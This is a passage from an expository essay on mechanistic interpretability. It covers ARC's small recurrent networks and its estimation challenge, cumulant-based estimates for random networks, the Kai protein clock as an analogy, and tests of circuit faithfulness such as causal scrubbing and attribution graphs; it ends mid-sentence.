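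Suppose $x_0$ is positive. After the first step the units hold $x_0$ and 0. After the second they hold $f(x_1 - a x_0)$ and $f(b x_0 - x_1)$, which leaves three possibilities.

| Region | Active units | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > b x_0$ | First | $p(a x_0 - x_1)$ |
| $a x_0 < x_1 < b x_0$ | Both | $(pa + qb)\,x_0 - (p + q)\,x_1$ |
| $x_1 < a x_0$ | Second | $q(b x_0 - x_1)$ |

In the top and bottom rows, $\Delta$ always has the right sign, because $a$ is at most 1 and $b$ is at least 1. In the middle row it has the right sign everywhere only if $pa + qb$ equals $p + q$. When $x_0$ is negative, the other unit stores it after the first step, and we get three similar regions with $c$ and $d$.

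In both middle regions, the two coefficients agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line tilted very slightly away from $x_0 = x_1$, and it is wrong only in the thin wedges between the two lines. Together these wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A pair of independent normal numbers is equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is about 1 in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This estimate takes only a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

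*AlgZoo* tallies the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four entries of $W$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two middle regions, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, and almost nothing is left to explain because the estimate is nearly exact. The 4 bits look like double counting. Only one unit is active in an outer region, so the ratio of the coefficients there is just $a$, $b$, $c$ or $d$, and the first line already includes the comparison of these with 1. Removing the 4 bits would lower the total to 36, but the conclusion would be the same.

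The other side of the comparison is less certain, because nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation went into this network. ARC's researchers say 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions almost equal. Their conclusion that they fully understand the network depends on this judgement.

Once we know where the errors come from, we can remove them. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are all exactly 1, the middle regions disappear. ARC's researchers built this version by hand, with +1 and −1 as the entries of $V$. On the inputs (3, 1), the first step gives $f(3) = 3$ and $f(-3) = 0$. The second step gives $f(-3 + 0 + 1) = 0$ and $f(3 - 0 - 1) = 2$.

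| Inputs | After step 1 | After step 2 | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | Second position |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | First position |

Both answers point to the 1. The network works for every pair of different numbers because its two units together preserve $x_0$ after the first step, one holding its positive part and the other its negative part. The second step then computes $x_1 - x_0$ in one unit and $x_0 - x_1$ in the other, and the positive one determines the answer.

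### Why checking every region stops working

We explained the 10-parameter network by going through its regions one at a time. ARC's researchers call this "brute force" and say they wouldn't count it as full understanding of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the cost gets out of hand. The smallest network has two regions after one step and six after two. If the number kept tripling, there would be 39,366 after ten steps. At one bit per region, the explanation would cost 39,366 bits, whereas the 432 weights of the largest of the three networks take up 13,824 bits if each is stored in 32. Training can't have put more bits of optimisation into the network than its weights can hold, so the explanation would fail the test by a wide margin. (With 16 hidden units, the number of regions would probably grow much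 faster.)

A list like this would be accurate and have no gaps, but it would be longer than the list of weights it is meant to explain. A description of every atom in a neuron has much the same fault. Each entry covers one region and gives no information about the next, whereas an inductive argument about a single step is the same length in bits however many steps the network takes. Brute force also fails by the other standard, because in the time it takes to check every region, sampling would give a very precise answer.

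Even the 32-parameter network is too deep for brute force alone. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to treat similar cases together and do fewer checks. Their two estimates of its accuracy rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation, and they roughly match the efficiency of sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

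### A running maximum in the 432-parameter network

With 16 hidden units and ten steps, ARC's researchers gave up on regions and looked for units whose role they could describe. After rescaling, they found that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Their updates are approximately

$$h_2(t+1) = f\big(h_2(t) + h_4(t)\big), \qquad h_4(t+1) = f\big(x_t - h_2(t) - h_4(t)\big).$$

Let $M_t$ be the largest of the first $t$ inputs, or zero if they are all negative. The claim is that after $t$ steps unit 2 holds $M_{t-1}$, the maximum as it stood one step earlier, and unit 4 holds $M_t - M_{t-1}$, the amount by which the latest input raised it. At the start everything is zero, so the claim holds if we count $M_{-1}$ as zero too. If it holds after $t$ steps, the two units add up to $M_t$. Unit 2 then becomes $f(M_t) = M_t$, since $M_t$ is never negative. Unit 4 becomes

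$$f(x_t - M_t) = \max(x_t, M_t) - M_t = M_{t+1} - M_t,$$

so the claim also holds after the next step.

Units 6 and 7 use these two. Unit 7 computes $f(M_t - x_t)$, which is how far the latest input falls short of the maximum. Unit 6 computes $f(M_{t-1} - x_t)$, using the older maximum, so it does not depend on the input just before the latest one. Unit 1 combines all four and does not depend on the input two steps before the latest one. The list 2, 5, 3, 1 illustrates the result if we treat the weights as exactly 0, 1 or −1.

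| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After the last input, unit 1 holds 2. Adding the latest input, 1, gives 3, which is the largest number in the list without the 5 and therefore the second-largest overall. Leaving out any other input would have given 5. A full set of these leave-one-out maxima therefore shows which input was the largest and how big the second-largest was, as long as at least two inputs are positive.

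ARC's researchers built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 hidden units and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't work in exactly the same way. The hand-built network shows how a network could find the second-largest number, much as Watson's idea of holes in RNA showed how a cell could put amino acids in order.

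They give three reasons why their account of the trained network is incomplete. They have described only five units, which have few strong connections, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. They haven't matched most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. And they treated weights as exactly 0, 1 or −1 when these were only close, without working out the resulting error, which grows as the units they describe become more complicated. ARC sees all of this as a single failure to turn what they know into a good estimate of the 95.3% figure.

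This verdict seems right, although the account of units 2 and 4 has no gaps, holds for any number of steps, and follows from the weights. It explains how the network keeps track of the largest number, but not how it finds the position of the second largest, which is what it was trained to do.

### What readers have added

ARC invited readers to design a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. Keane took up the problem and found that ablating almost any unit badly reduced the network's accuracy, so the 11 undescribed units can't be ignored. Keane also found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. The hidden state follows a spiral over the steps, and the output weights turn its angle into a position. A smaller shift in the state, about a quarter as large, distinguishes the two orders.

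When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. This made the mechanism much easier to see, and it suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. But because the network makes no mistakes on these simplified lists, explaining how it handles them would not meet the challenge, which is to estimate how often it makes mistakes on ordinary lists. To do that, Keane would have to bring the eight numbers back and deduce the spiral and the shift from the weights instead of measuring them.

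Nobody appears to have published a method that meets it. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) still describes good estimates for trained networks as hard to get, "even for tiny models". ARC plans to start with untrained networks and then adapt its methods to each step of training.

### Estimating networks with random weights

Wu and colleagues took that first step with feed-forward networks in which every layer has the same number of units, $n$, and every weight is random. Their method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs.

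The first layer shows how this is possible without running any inputs. Each unit multiplies independent standard normal numbers by its weights and adds the results, so the sum is also normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation $s$ equal to the square root of the sum of the unit's squared weights. After $f$ replaces negative values with zero, the average is exactly $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.80 when $s$ is 2.

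Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent. Wu and colleagues describe the activations at each layer with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones measure how pairs of units vary together, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order, and ignores the rest. Tracking higher orders takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

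They prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of their method reaches a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they ran most of their experiments with the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero. For networks 256 units wide, their method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, sampling did better once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

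The method works best on rare events. Wu and colleagues put a threshold at the end of the network, so that the network's average output became the probability of crossing the threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, their relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. A sample of that size would contain no such event about 99% of the time. ARC cares about estimation because of rare events. Winer hopes to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic without waiting for an example.

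These networks have no learned mechanism, though, so the results don't yet show that the approach can explain one. Wu and colleagues say their guarantees don't extend to trained networks, and suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part. They also leave open what happens when the weights aren't independent of each other. The weights of an unrolled recurrent network aren't independent, because every layer has the same ones.

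### A contest that sampling mostly won

In June 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimates of random networks. Contestants could use any method, but ARC's researchers strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give methods like Wu and colleagues' a better chance.

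Depth was the main obstacle. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the entries with published methods. The best new version of the cumulant approach cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of a good fixed set of test inputs on the same networks. An earlier edition of the census reports that the third-order method's error grew by a factor of 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8 as the number of layers doubled from 4 to 8, 16 and 32. In a simpler version that tracks only averages and pairs, errors in the averages pass from layer to layer without shrinking, so they build up much as they do when we predict parity one step at a time.

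*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) runs each network on a fixed set of 66,048 inputs, spread very evenly in all directions, and averages the outputs. The inputs don't depend on the network's weights. This entry scored 4.2 times better than the organisers' sampling reference on a measure that combines error and computation. It returned zeros for 30 of the 32 layers because only the last layer counted.

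That is a very good prediction, but it involves no understanding of any particular network. It shows why ARC's first standard has to include the word "mechanistic", because an estimate can beat sampling without explaining anything.

### Whether predicting accuracy is the right test

ARC's researchers tried to replace that word with a purely mathematical criterion. With $N$ samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to $1/N$, so its total over all sample sizes grows without limit, as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ does. They conjectured that there is always a mechanistic method for which this total is finite. In that case, they might have been able to find mechanistic methods just by searching for methods with a finite total, a task well suited to AI systems. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal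 OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture, which they verified with a proof checker. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle itself. They also point out that carefully spaced inputs often achieve a finite total without being mechanistic, so the test would have accepted methods like skye_nygaard's even if the conjecture were true.

For now, people have to decide what counts as mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside prizes for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. ARC awards these prizes at its discretion, not by score, so it doesn't treat a good score in its contest as proof of understanding.

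Requiring an estimate still has the great advantage of leaving no room for filler terms. To derive 95.3% from the weights, you need to know how far units 2 and 4 deviate from an exact running maximum, how often such deviations change the answer, and what the other 11 units contribute. The estimate also has to be about the trained network, so a design for a different network with 99% accuracy doesn't help.

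A single accuracy estimate can be right for the wrong reasons, however. If an account overestimates the errors on lists that begin with the largest number and underestimates them on the others, the two mistakes may cancel. ARC tests a method on many noisy copies of the network, which helps because the estimate then has to change with the accuracy as the weights change. This is close to Craver's requirement that an explanation show what would happen if the parts were different. But the test still doesn't show whether we can use the account to identify which lists the network gets wrong. We could ask for separate estimates for lists in which the largest number comes first and lists in which it comes last, or for the average activation of each unit. This would fit ARC's aims, since its researchers ultimately want to estimate any quantity of interest, and accuracy is only their first target.

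An explanation may also be too large for anyone to follow. In a layer of 256 units, the third-order cumulants alone are about 2.8 million different numbers. A program can pass them through the network and get an excellent estimate, but nobody could read them and say how the network works. *AlgZoo* acknowledges this by describing ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as "interpretability". Machamer and colleagues wanted a description of a mechanism to make the phenomenon intelligible, and an estimate like this might not do that.

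For the 10-parameter network, the same few facts about its weights give the error rate and let us see how the network works. For the 432-parameter network, we get these separately. The running maximum is easy to understand but doesn't give us the accuracy. We can estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 points from 10,000 sampled runs, but these don't explain the mechanism.

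## Testing whether the parts described are enough

ARC tests an account of a network by checking whether it yields the network's accuracy. Biologists can sometimes test an account more directly, by putting together the parts they have described and seeing whether the phenomenon appears.

Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, points out that philosophers had listed what a satisfactory account of a mechanism should contain but had not explained how to show that nothing was missing. Baetu proposes testing an account by simulation. We write equations for the parts, using the properties and organisation the account describes, and check whether the simulated mechanism produces the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is a 24-hour rhythm and the equations give a six-hour one, the account has an omission or a mistake.

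A successful simulation shows only that the parts could produce the phenomenon, much as ARC's hand-built network shows only one way to find the second-largest number.

### A clock in a test tube

The cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus*, a single-celled photosynthetic organism, keeps a daily rhythm with three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. During the day, KaiA stimulates KaiC to attach phosphate groups to itself. At night, KaiB blocks KaiA, and KaiC loses the phosphate groups.

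In 2005 biologists purified the three proteins and mixed them with ATP. Van der Vlist, de Vries and Kamenz (2025) report in *In vitro reconstitution of biological oscillators* that the amount of phosphate on KaiC rose and fell about once every 24 hours for at least three days. Warming the mixture from 25 to 35 °C shortened the period only from 22 hours to 20, much as in the living cell. The test tube contained no genes, so this rhythm doesn't need a loop in which a protein suppresses its own gene. Biologists had usually thought of daily clocks as such loops, like the one involving *per* in the fruit fly.

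The experiment showed that three proteins and ATP were enough, but it didn't show how they kept time. The total amount of phosphate can't be the clock's whole state, because it passes through the same level twice a day, once while rising and once while falling, so it fails the test for carried state that we applied to the Krebs cycle and the neuron.

Whether KaiC gains or loses phosphate depends on which of its two sites, T and S, the phosphate occupies. T fills first, then S, and then T empties, which leaves phosphate only at S. This form of KaiC works with KaiB to inactivate KaiA, so KaiC keeps losing phosphate until little of the S form remains and KaiA becomes active again. Biologists tested this by starting the clock with different mixtures of the forms. Total phosphate rose at first when most of it was at T and fell at first when most of it was at S.

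They also measured how fast the forms turn into one another in mixtures that don't oscillate, and put these rates into equations, which gave a rhythm of about 21 hours. Nobody had adjusted the rates to fit the rhythm, so this test is very close to what Baetu asks for.

The first test-tube clock ran a little faster than the one in the cell, and its swings were smaller and faded slightly. An extended version in 2021 included the proteins that relay the clock's timing to the cell's genes, and with the right proportions it ran for up to 192 hours without fading. A list of parts would not be enough without their amounts, because the rhythm stops if there is too much KaiA, and there has to be at least as much KaiB as KaiC.

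The living cell also keeps making and breaking down the Kai proteins. In *Coupling of a Core Post-Translational Pacemaker to a Slave Transcription/Translation Feedback Loop*, Qin, Byrne and colleagues (2010) describe the protein clock as a pacemaker coupled to a loop of gene expression. Van der Vlist and colleagues still consider it an open question how protein production and breakdown affect the rhythm. The three proteins are enough to produce a rhythm in a test tube, which is a narrower phenomenon than timekeeping in a growing cell.

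### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Researchers cannot run a few attention heads on their own, so they run the whole network and neutralise everything outside the circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to define three tests and applied them to GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

The model can finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues explain this in three main steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John". A final group, the name movers, copies the remaining name.

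They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the other name. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every head outside it is neutralised. They neutralised a head by replacing its activation with its average on similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name comes next but not which one. $M$ is the whole model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with the parts in $K$ also neutralised.

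- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every part $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so every part matters in some condition.

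To see why faithfulness isn't enough, take a model with two parts, A and B. Part A adds 4 to the logit difference. Part B is a backup that makes up the shortfall when A adds less than 4, so it normally adds nothing. Neutralising a part sets its contribution to zero.

| Parts neutralised | Whole model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
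| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | – | 0 |

The circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful. But when we neutralise A, the model still scores 4 while the circuit scores 0, so the A-only circuit fails the completeness test by the widest possible margin. The circuit containing both A and B passes that test. B also passes the minimality test, because it changes the score by 4 when A is neutralised.

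Whether B belongs in the account depends on which phenomenon we want to explain. Silencing B doesn't change the model's ordinary answers, so arguably we should leave it out under Craver and Kaplan's norm of including only what is relevant. But we need B if we also want to explain why the model keeps working without A. Requiring completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense means choosing this broader phenomenon, much as Craver did when he included a nerve's behaviour under laboratory conditions in the action potential.

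When Wang and colleagues neutralised all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added eight of these backups to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads. The circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness was harder to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when the researchers neutralised random subsets or whole groups of heads with the same role. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09. Every part passed the minimality test, though some had effects of only about 1%.

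A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model. If we judged only by faithfulness, we would prefer it to the 26-head circuit, but the simpler circuit was much easier to prove incomplete.

The circuit also leaves out GPT-2's MLPs, the small feed-forward networks in every layer that process each token separately. This omission doesn't affect any of these scores, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their tests of the circuit. In a separate experiment, they found that the model couldn't do the task if they knocked out every MLP after the first. The 87% is therefore what the 26 heads achieve with help from the MLPs, and the account doesn't explain that help.

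### Swapping whatever the account allows

These three tests need only a list of heads, so swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate detector" would not change the scores. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that also tests claims about what the parts compute.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to our account, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines their results. The third number doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing tests this as follows:

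1. Draw the account as a diagram of simple calculations and match each one to a part of the network.
2. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and start from the output.
3. For each part in the account, pick a random input on which the matching calculation gives the same result. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3. Use the new input to compute that part's activation.
4. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, with a fresh input for each, until you reach the network's inputs.
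5. Wherever the account treats something as irrelevant, use its activation on a random input.
6. Compute the output from this patchwork, and repeat for many inputs to get the average performance.

If the account is right, none of these swaps should hurt the network's performance much. We also have to consider how specific the account is, because one that treats every activation's exact value as relevant permits almost no swaps and gets a nearly perfect score without explaining anything.

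Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. It recovered 88% of the model's performance with an account of which heads matter and how one kind of head gets its information. Adding a more detailed description of another head lowered the figure to 72%. The second test was on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by predicting "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The usual simple account of these heads recovered only 35%. A revised account, which allowed the heads to compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by some extra routes, recovered 86%.

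We can apply the same idea to a recurrent network by swapping hidden states between runs. In the account of ARC's 432-parameter network, units 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. After the inputs 2, 5 they hold 2 and 3, and after 5, 2 they hold 5 and 0. Both pairs add up to 5, so they should be interchangeable under an account that mentions only the running maximum. Suppose the next input is 3. Units 2 and 4 then become 5 and 0 whichever pair we started with, so the account passes as an explanation of the running maximum. But unit 6, which uses the older maximum, becomes 0 from the first pair and 2 from the second, so the rest of the network depends on something the account leaves out.

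Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. An account can also pass the test while omitting important parts. Suppose it leaves out one part that improves performance by 1 and another that reduces it by 1. Scrubbing removes both contributions, and the score stays the same. This could happen in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found heads that make the model less likely to predict the correct name. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to an account to expose such omissions.

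Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later called it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an account explains. He also concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any non-toy model, and thought researchers had been slow to adopt the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that accounts of some toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic, had passed the test quite well. Both claims can be true because they concern models of very different sizes.

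### Counting what an attribution graph leaves over

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, include a record of what the explanation is missing. To make one, the researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs made of features that are each active on only a few inputs, which makes them easier to interpret than ordinary units. The graph shows how strongly the tokens and features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

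The replacement never reproduces the MLPs exactly, so the researchers compute the difference at each layer and token for the prompt being studied and add it back as an error node. The graph then gives exactly the same output as the model, but the error nodes have no incoming arrows because nobody has explained where their contents come from.

Two scores measure how much depends on these nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that come from tokens or features, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. (It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness.)

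For example, suppose 80% of the output's input comes from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 70% of its own input from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%,$$

and the completeness score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} \approx 76\%.$$

The replacement score falls as chains get longer. If each of ten steps takes 90% of its input from features, only about 35% of the influence can be traced back to the tokens, although the completeness score is still about 90%.

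This is a good habit because readers can see how much of the prediction is still unexplained. But the original graphs also hold each head's attention fixed at its values from the run, so they don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. Neither score reflects this gap, even though steering attention is the central step in the Mary and John example.

### Recent scores

Most researchers now use software to search for circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four search methods on four tasks for which other researchers had already published circuits. The models had to predict an indirect object, complete a range of years with a later year, fill in the documentation of a Python function, and predict a letter of an acronym. Two of the methods, EAP and EAP-IG, estimate each connection's effect from gradients. ACDC tries removing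 connections, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep.

The table gives the percentage of new prompts on which a circuit's answer agrees with the whole model's. For the year task, any later year counts. Each method had to find circuits of the same size as the published one.

| Task | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
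| Later year | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Python documentation | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronym | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

Results vary more between tasks than between most of the methods. On the documentation task, no circuit agrees with the model much more than a third of the time. On the indirect-object task, the published circuit agrees with the model 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for that circuit because they measured how much of the model's margin in favour of the right name it reproduces. A circuit can have a smaller margin than the model and still give the same answer.

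Geng and colleagues also used ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models that researchers trained to contain known mechanisms. EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% on each task. They scored slightly higher than the known mechanism on nine tasks and tied with it on the tenth. A very high score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right circuit. Beating random sets of connections is even weaker evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set.

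Published circuits may also contain parts they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reports that two such circuits approximated the model about as well after 20% of their connections were removed.

### How much the scores depend on the test

Wang and colleagues' 87% depends on how the test is run. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with different procedures. The score rose substantially when they neutralised individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they used activations from other sentences instead of averages, and also when they neutralised heads at every token instead of only at the positions outside the circuit. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more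 strongly than the full model did.

The percentage of the model's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. If we average first, we get 2.5 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit recovers 80%. If we compute a percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They also found that the results varied very widely between prompts, with the circuit matching the model reasonably well on average but being far off on many individual sentences.

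A circuit's score also depends on which sentences it is tested on. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits that EAP found in GPT-2. A circuit found using sentences with the repeated name second scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with it first. Another, found using sentences with two names, scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. These circuits kept only 5% of the connections and did badly even on the sentences used to find them, so we can't infer from them how well a good circuit would transfer.

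These choices affect current research. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how four open models represent the difference between living and non-living things, uses the score

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

Here $m$ is a logit difference. The clean prompt is the original, and the corrupt prompt is a minimally changed version of it. The patched run uses the corrupt prompt but takes the circuit's activations from the clean run. If the clean value is 4, the corrupt value −4 and the patched value 2.8, the score is 6.8/8, or 85%. The study uses 85% as its threshold and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches it. It计算s a percentage for each pair of prompts and then averages them, which gave higher scores in Miller and colleagues' test than averaging first. They also point out that pasting clean activations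 into a corrupt run lets the clean signal travel through connections outside the circuit. An 85% score measured this way isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to explain, not that the scores are meaningless. Their best evidence comes from a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from a known algorithm. The transformer computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. But replacing the activation with zero removes the positions, so the circuit does need it. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the right circuit because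 the researchers testing them had used zeros to define that circuit and activations from other inputs to search for it. When the definition and the search both used activations from other inputs, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

This reply works well for the choice of replacement, because that choice determines the contrast we want to explain. Using averages over similar sentences, we ask why the model outputs "Mary" rather than another name, whereas using zeros, we also ask why it outputs a name at all. The reply is less helpful for the order of averaging or the spread between prompts, because nobody's question about GPT-2 depends on whether they divide before or after averaging.

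Geng and colleagues also report that a common faithfulness score, based on the full output probabilities, can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. They judged a circuit by how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. When the replacement values came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Most of these errors were small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points in agreement with the model's answer. The loss could be much larger when the replacement values were zeros. In that case, on the year task, with circuits that Geng and colleagues had made by editing the published one, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of about 25 points in those pairs.

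They attribute the wrong rankings to the altered activations outside the circuit, which give its parts inputs that the intact model would never produce. This affects some circuits more than others. To test the explanation, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. This corrected 96 of the rankings, on new prompts as well as the ones used to find the correction. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and counted a pair as corrected if any attempt succeeded, so the figure of 96 probably overstates how reliable the effect is. Restoring only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections still corrected 60 rankings.

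Their standard has a similar weakness, because they also measured agreement with the model while replacing activations outside the circuit. The results show that two reasonable tests often disagree, but they don't show which of two circuits is closer to what the intact model does.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) addresses this fragility by combining six kinds of test in one software package. Among other things, the tests check whether a search finds the same circuit in different samples of the data and whether the circuit still works under a family of corruptions. This is better than relying on one number, but when a circuit does well on some tests and badly on others, the researcher still has to decide which ones matter for the phenomenon.

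### Finding the parts is not yet describing the mechanism

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues warn that many studies treat finding the components that affect a behaviour as explaining it. A study may find an important neuron without specifying what operation it performs, or map a circuit without breaking it down into a sequence of parts and activities. Such an account has gaps under Machamer and colleagues' definition, however well the circuit scores on tests.

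Vilas and colleagues use factual recall to show the harm in identifying a model's parts without working out the steps of its computation. Researchers had found that MLPs in the middle layers of a GPT model carry factual information, which suggested that these were the right place to change a fact. Later experiments showed that intervening there doesn't necessarily change it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had misjudged what the MLPs do because they had never worked out, step by step, how the model produces its answer. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood what each part contributed much better once they had a hypothesis about the steps of the computation.

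Vilas and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' work as a good example of going further. The label "name mover" describes what a head does, and Wang and colleagues tested that description separately from the circuit's scores. They took the model's internal state at a name, passed it through a head's weights as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens that the result favoured most. It was in more than 95% of samples for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They didn't have time to run the corresponding check on the heads that detect a repeated name, so their evidence is weaker for the first step of the account than for the last.

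## Whether more than one account can fit the same network

Several different accounts of a single network may pass every test we give them, which raises doubts about what we have learned about that network. A less worrying problem is that two networks may give the same answers by different mechanisms. A correct account of one is then false of the other, which limits how far we can generalise from one network.

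### Same answers, different mechanisms

Boone and Piccinini's reason for leaving exact weights out of an ideal account applies only if networks trained on the same task work alike. Such networks don't always work alike, even on a task as simple as modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 gives 11. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small transformers learn at least two quite different algorithms for this task.

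In both algorithms the network places each number at an angle on a circle. Call the two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The Clock algorithm adds them, which requires multiplication, because

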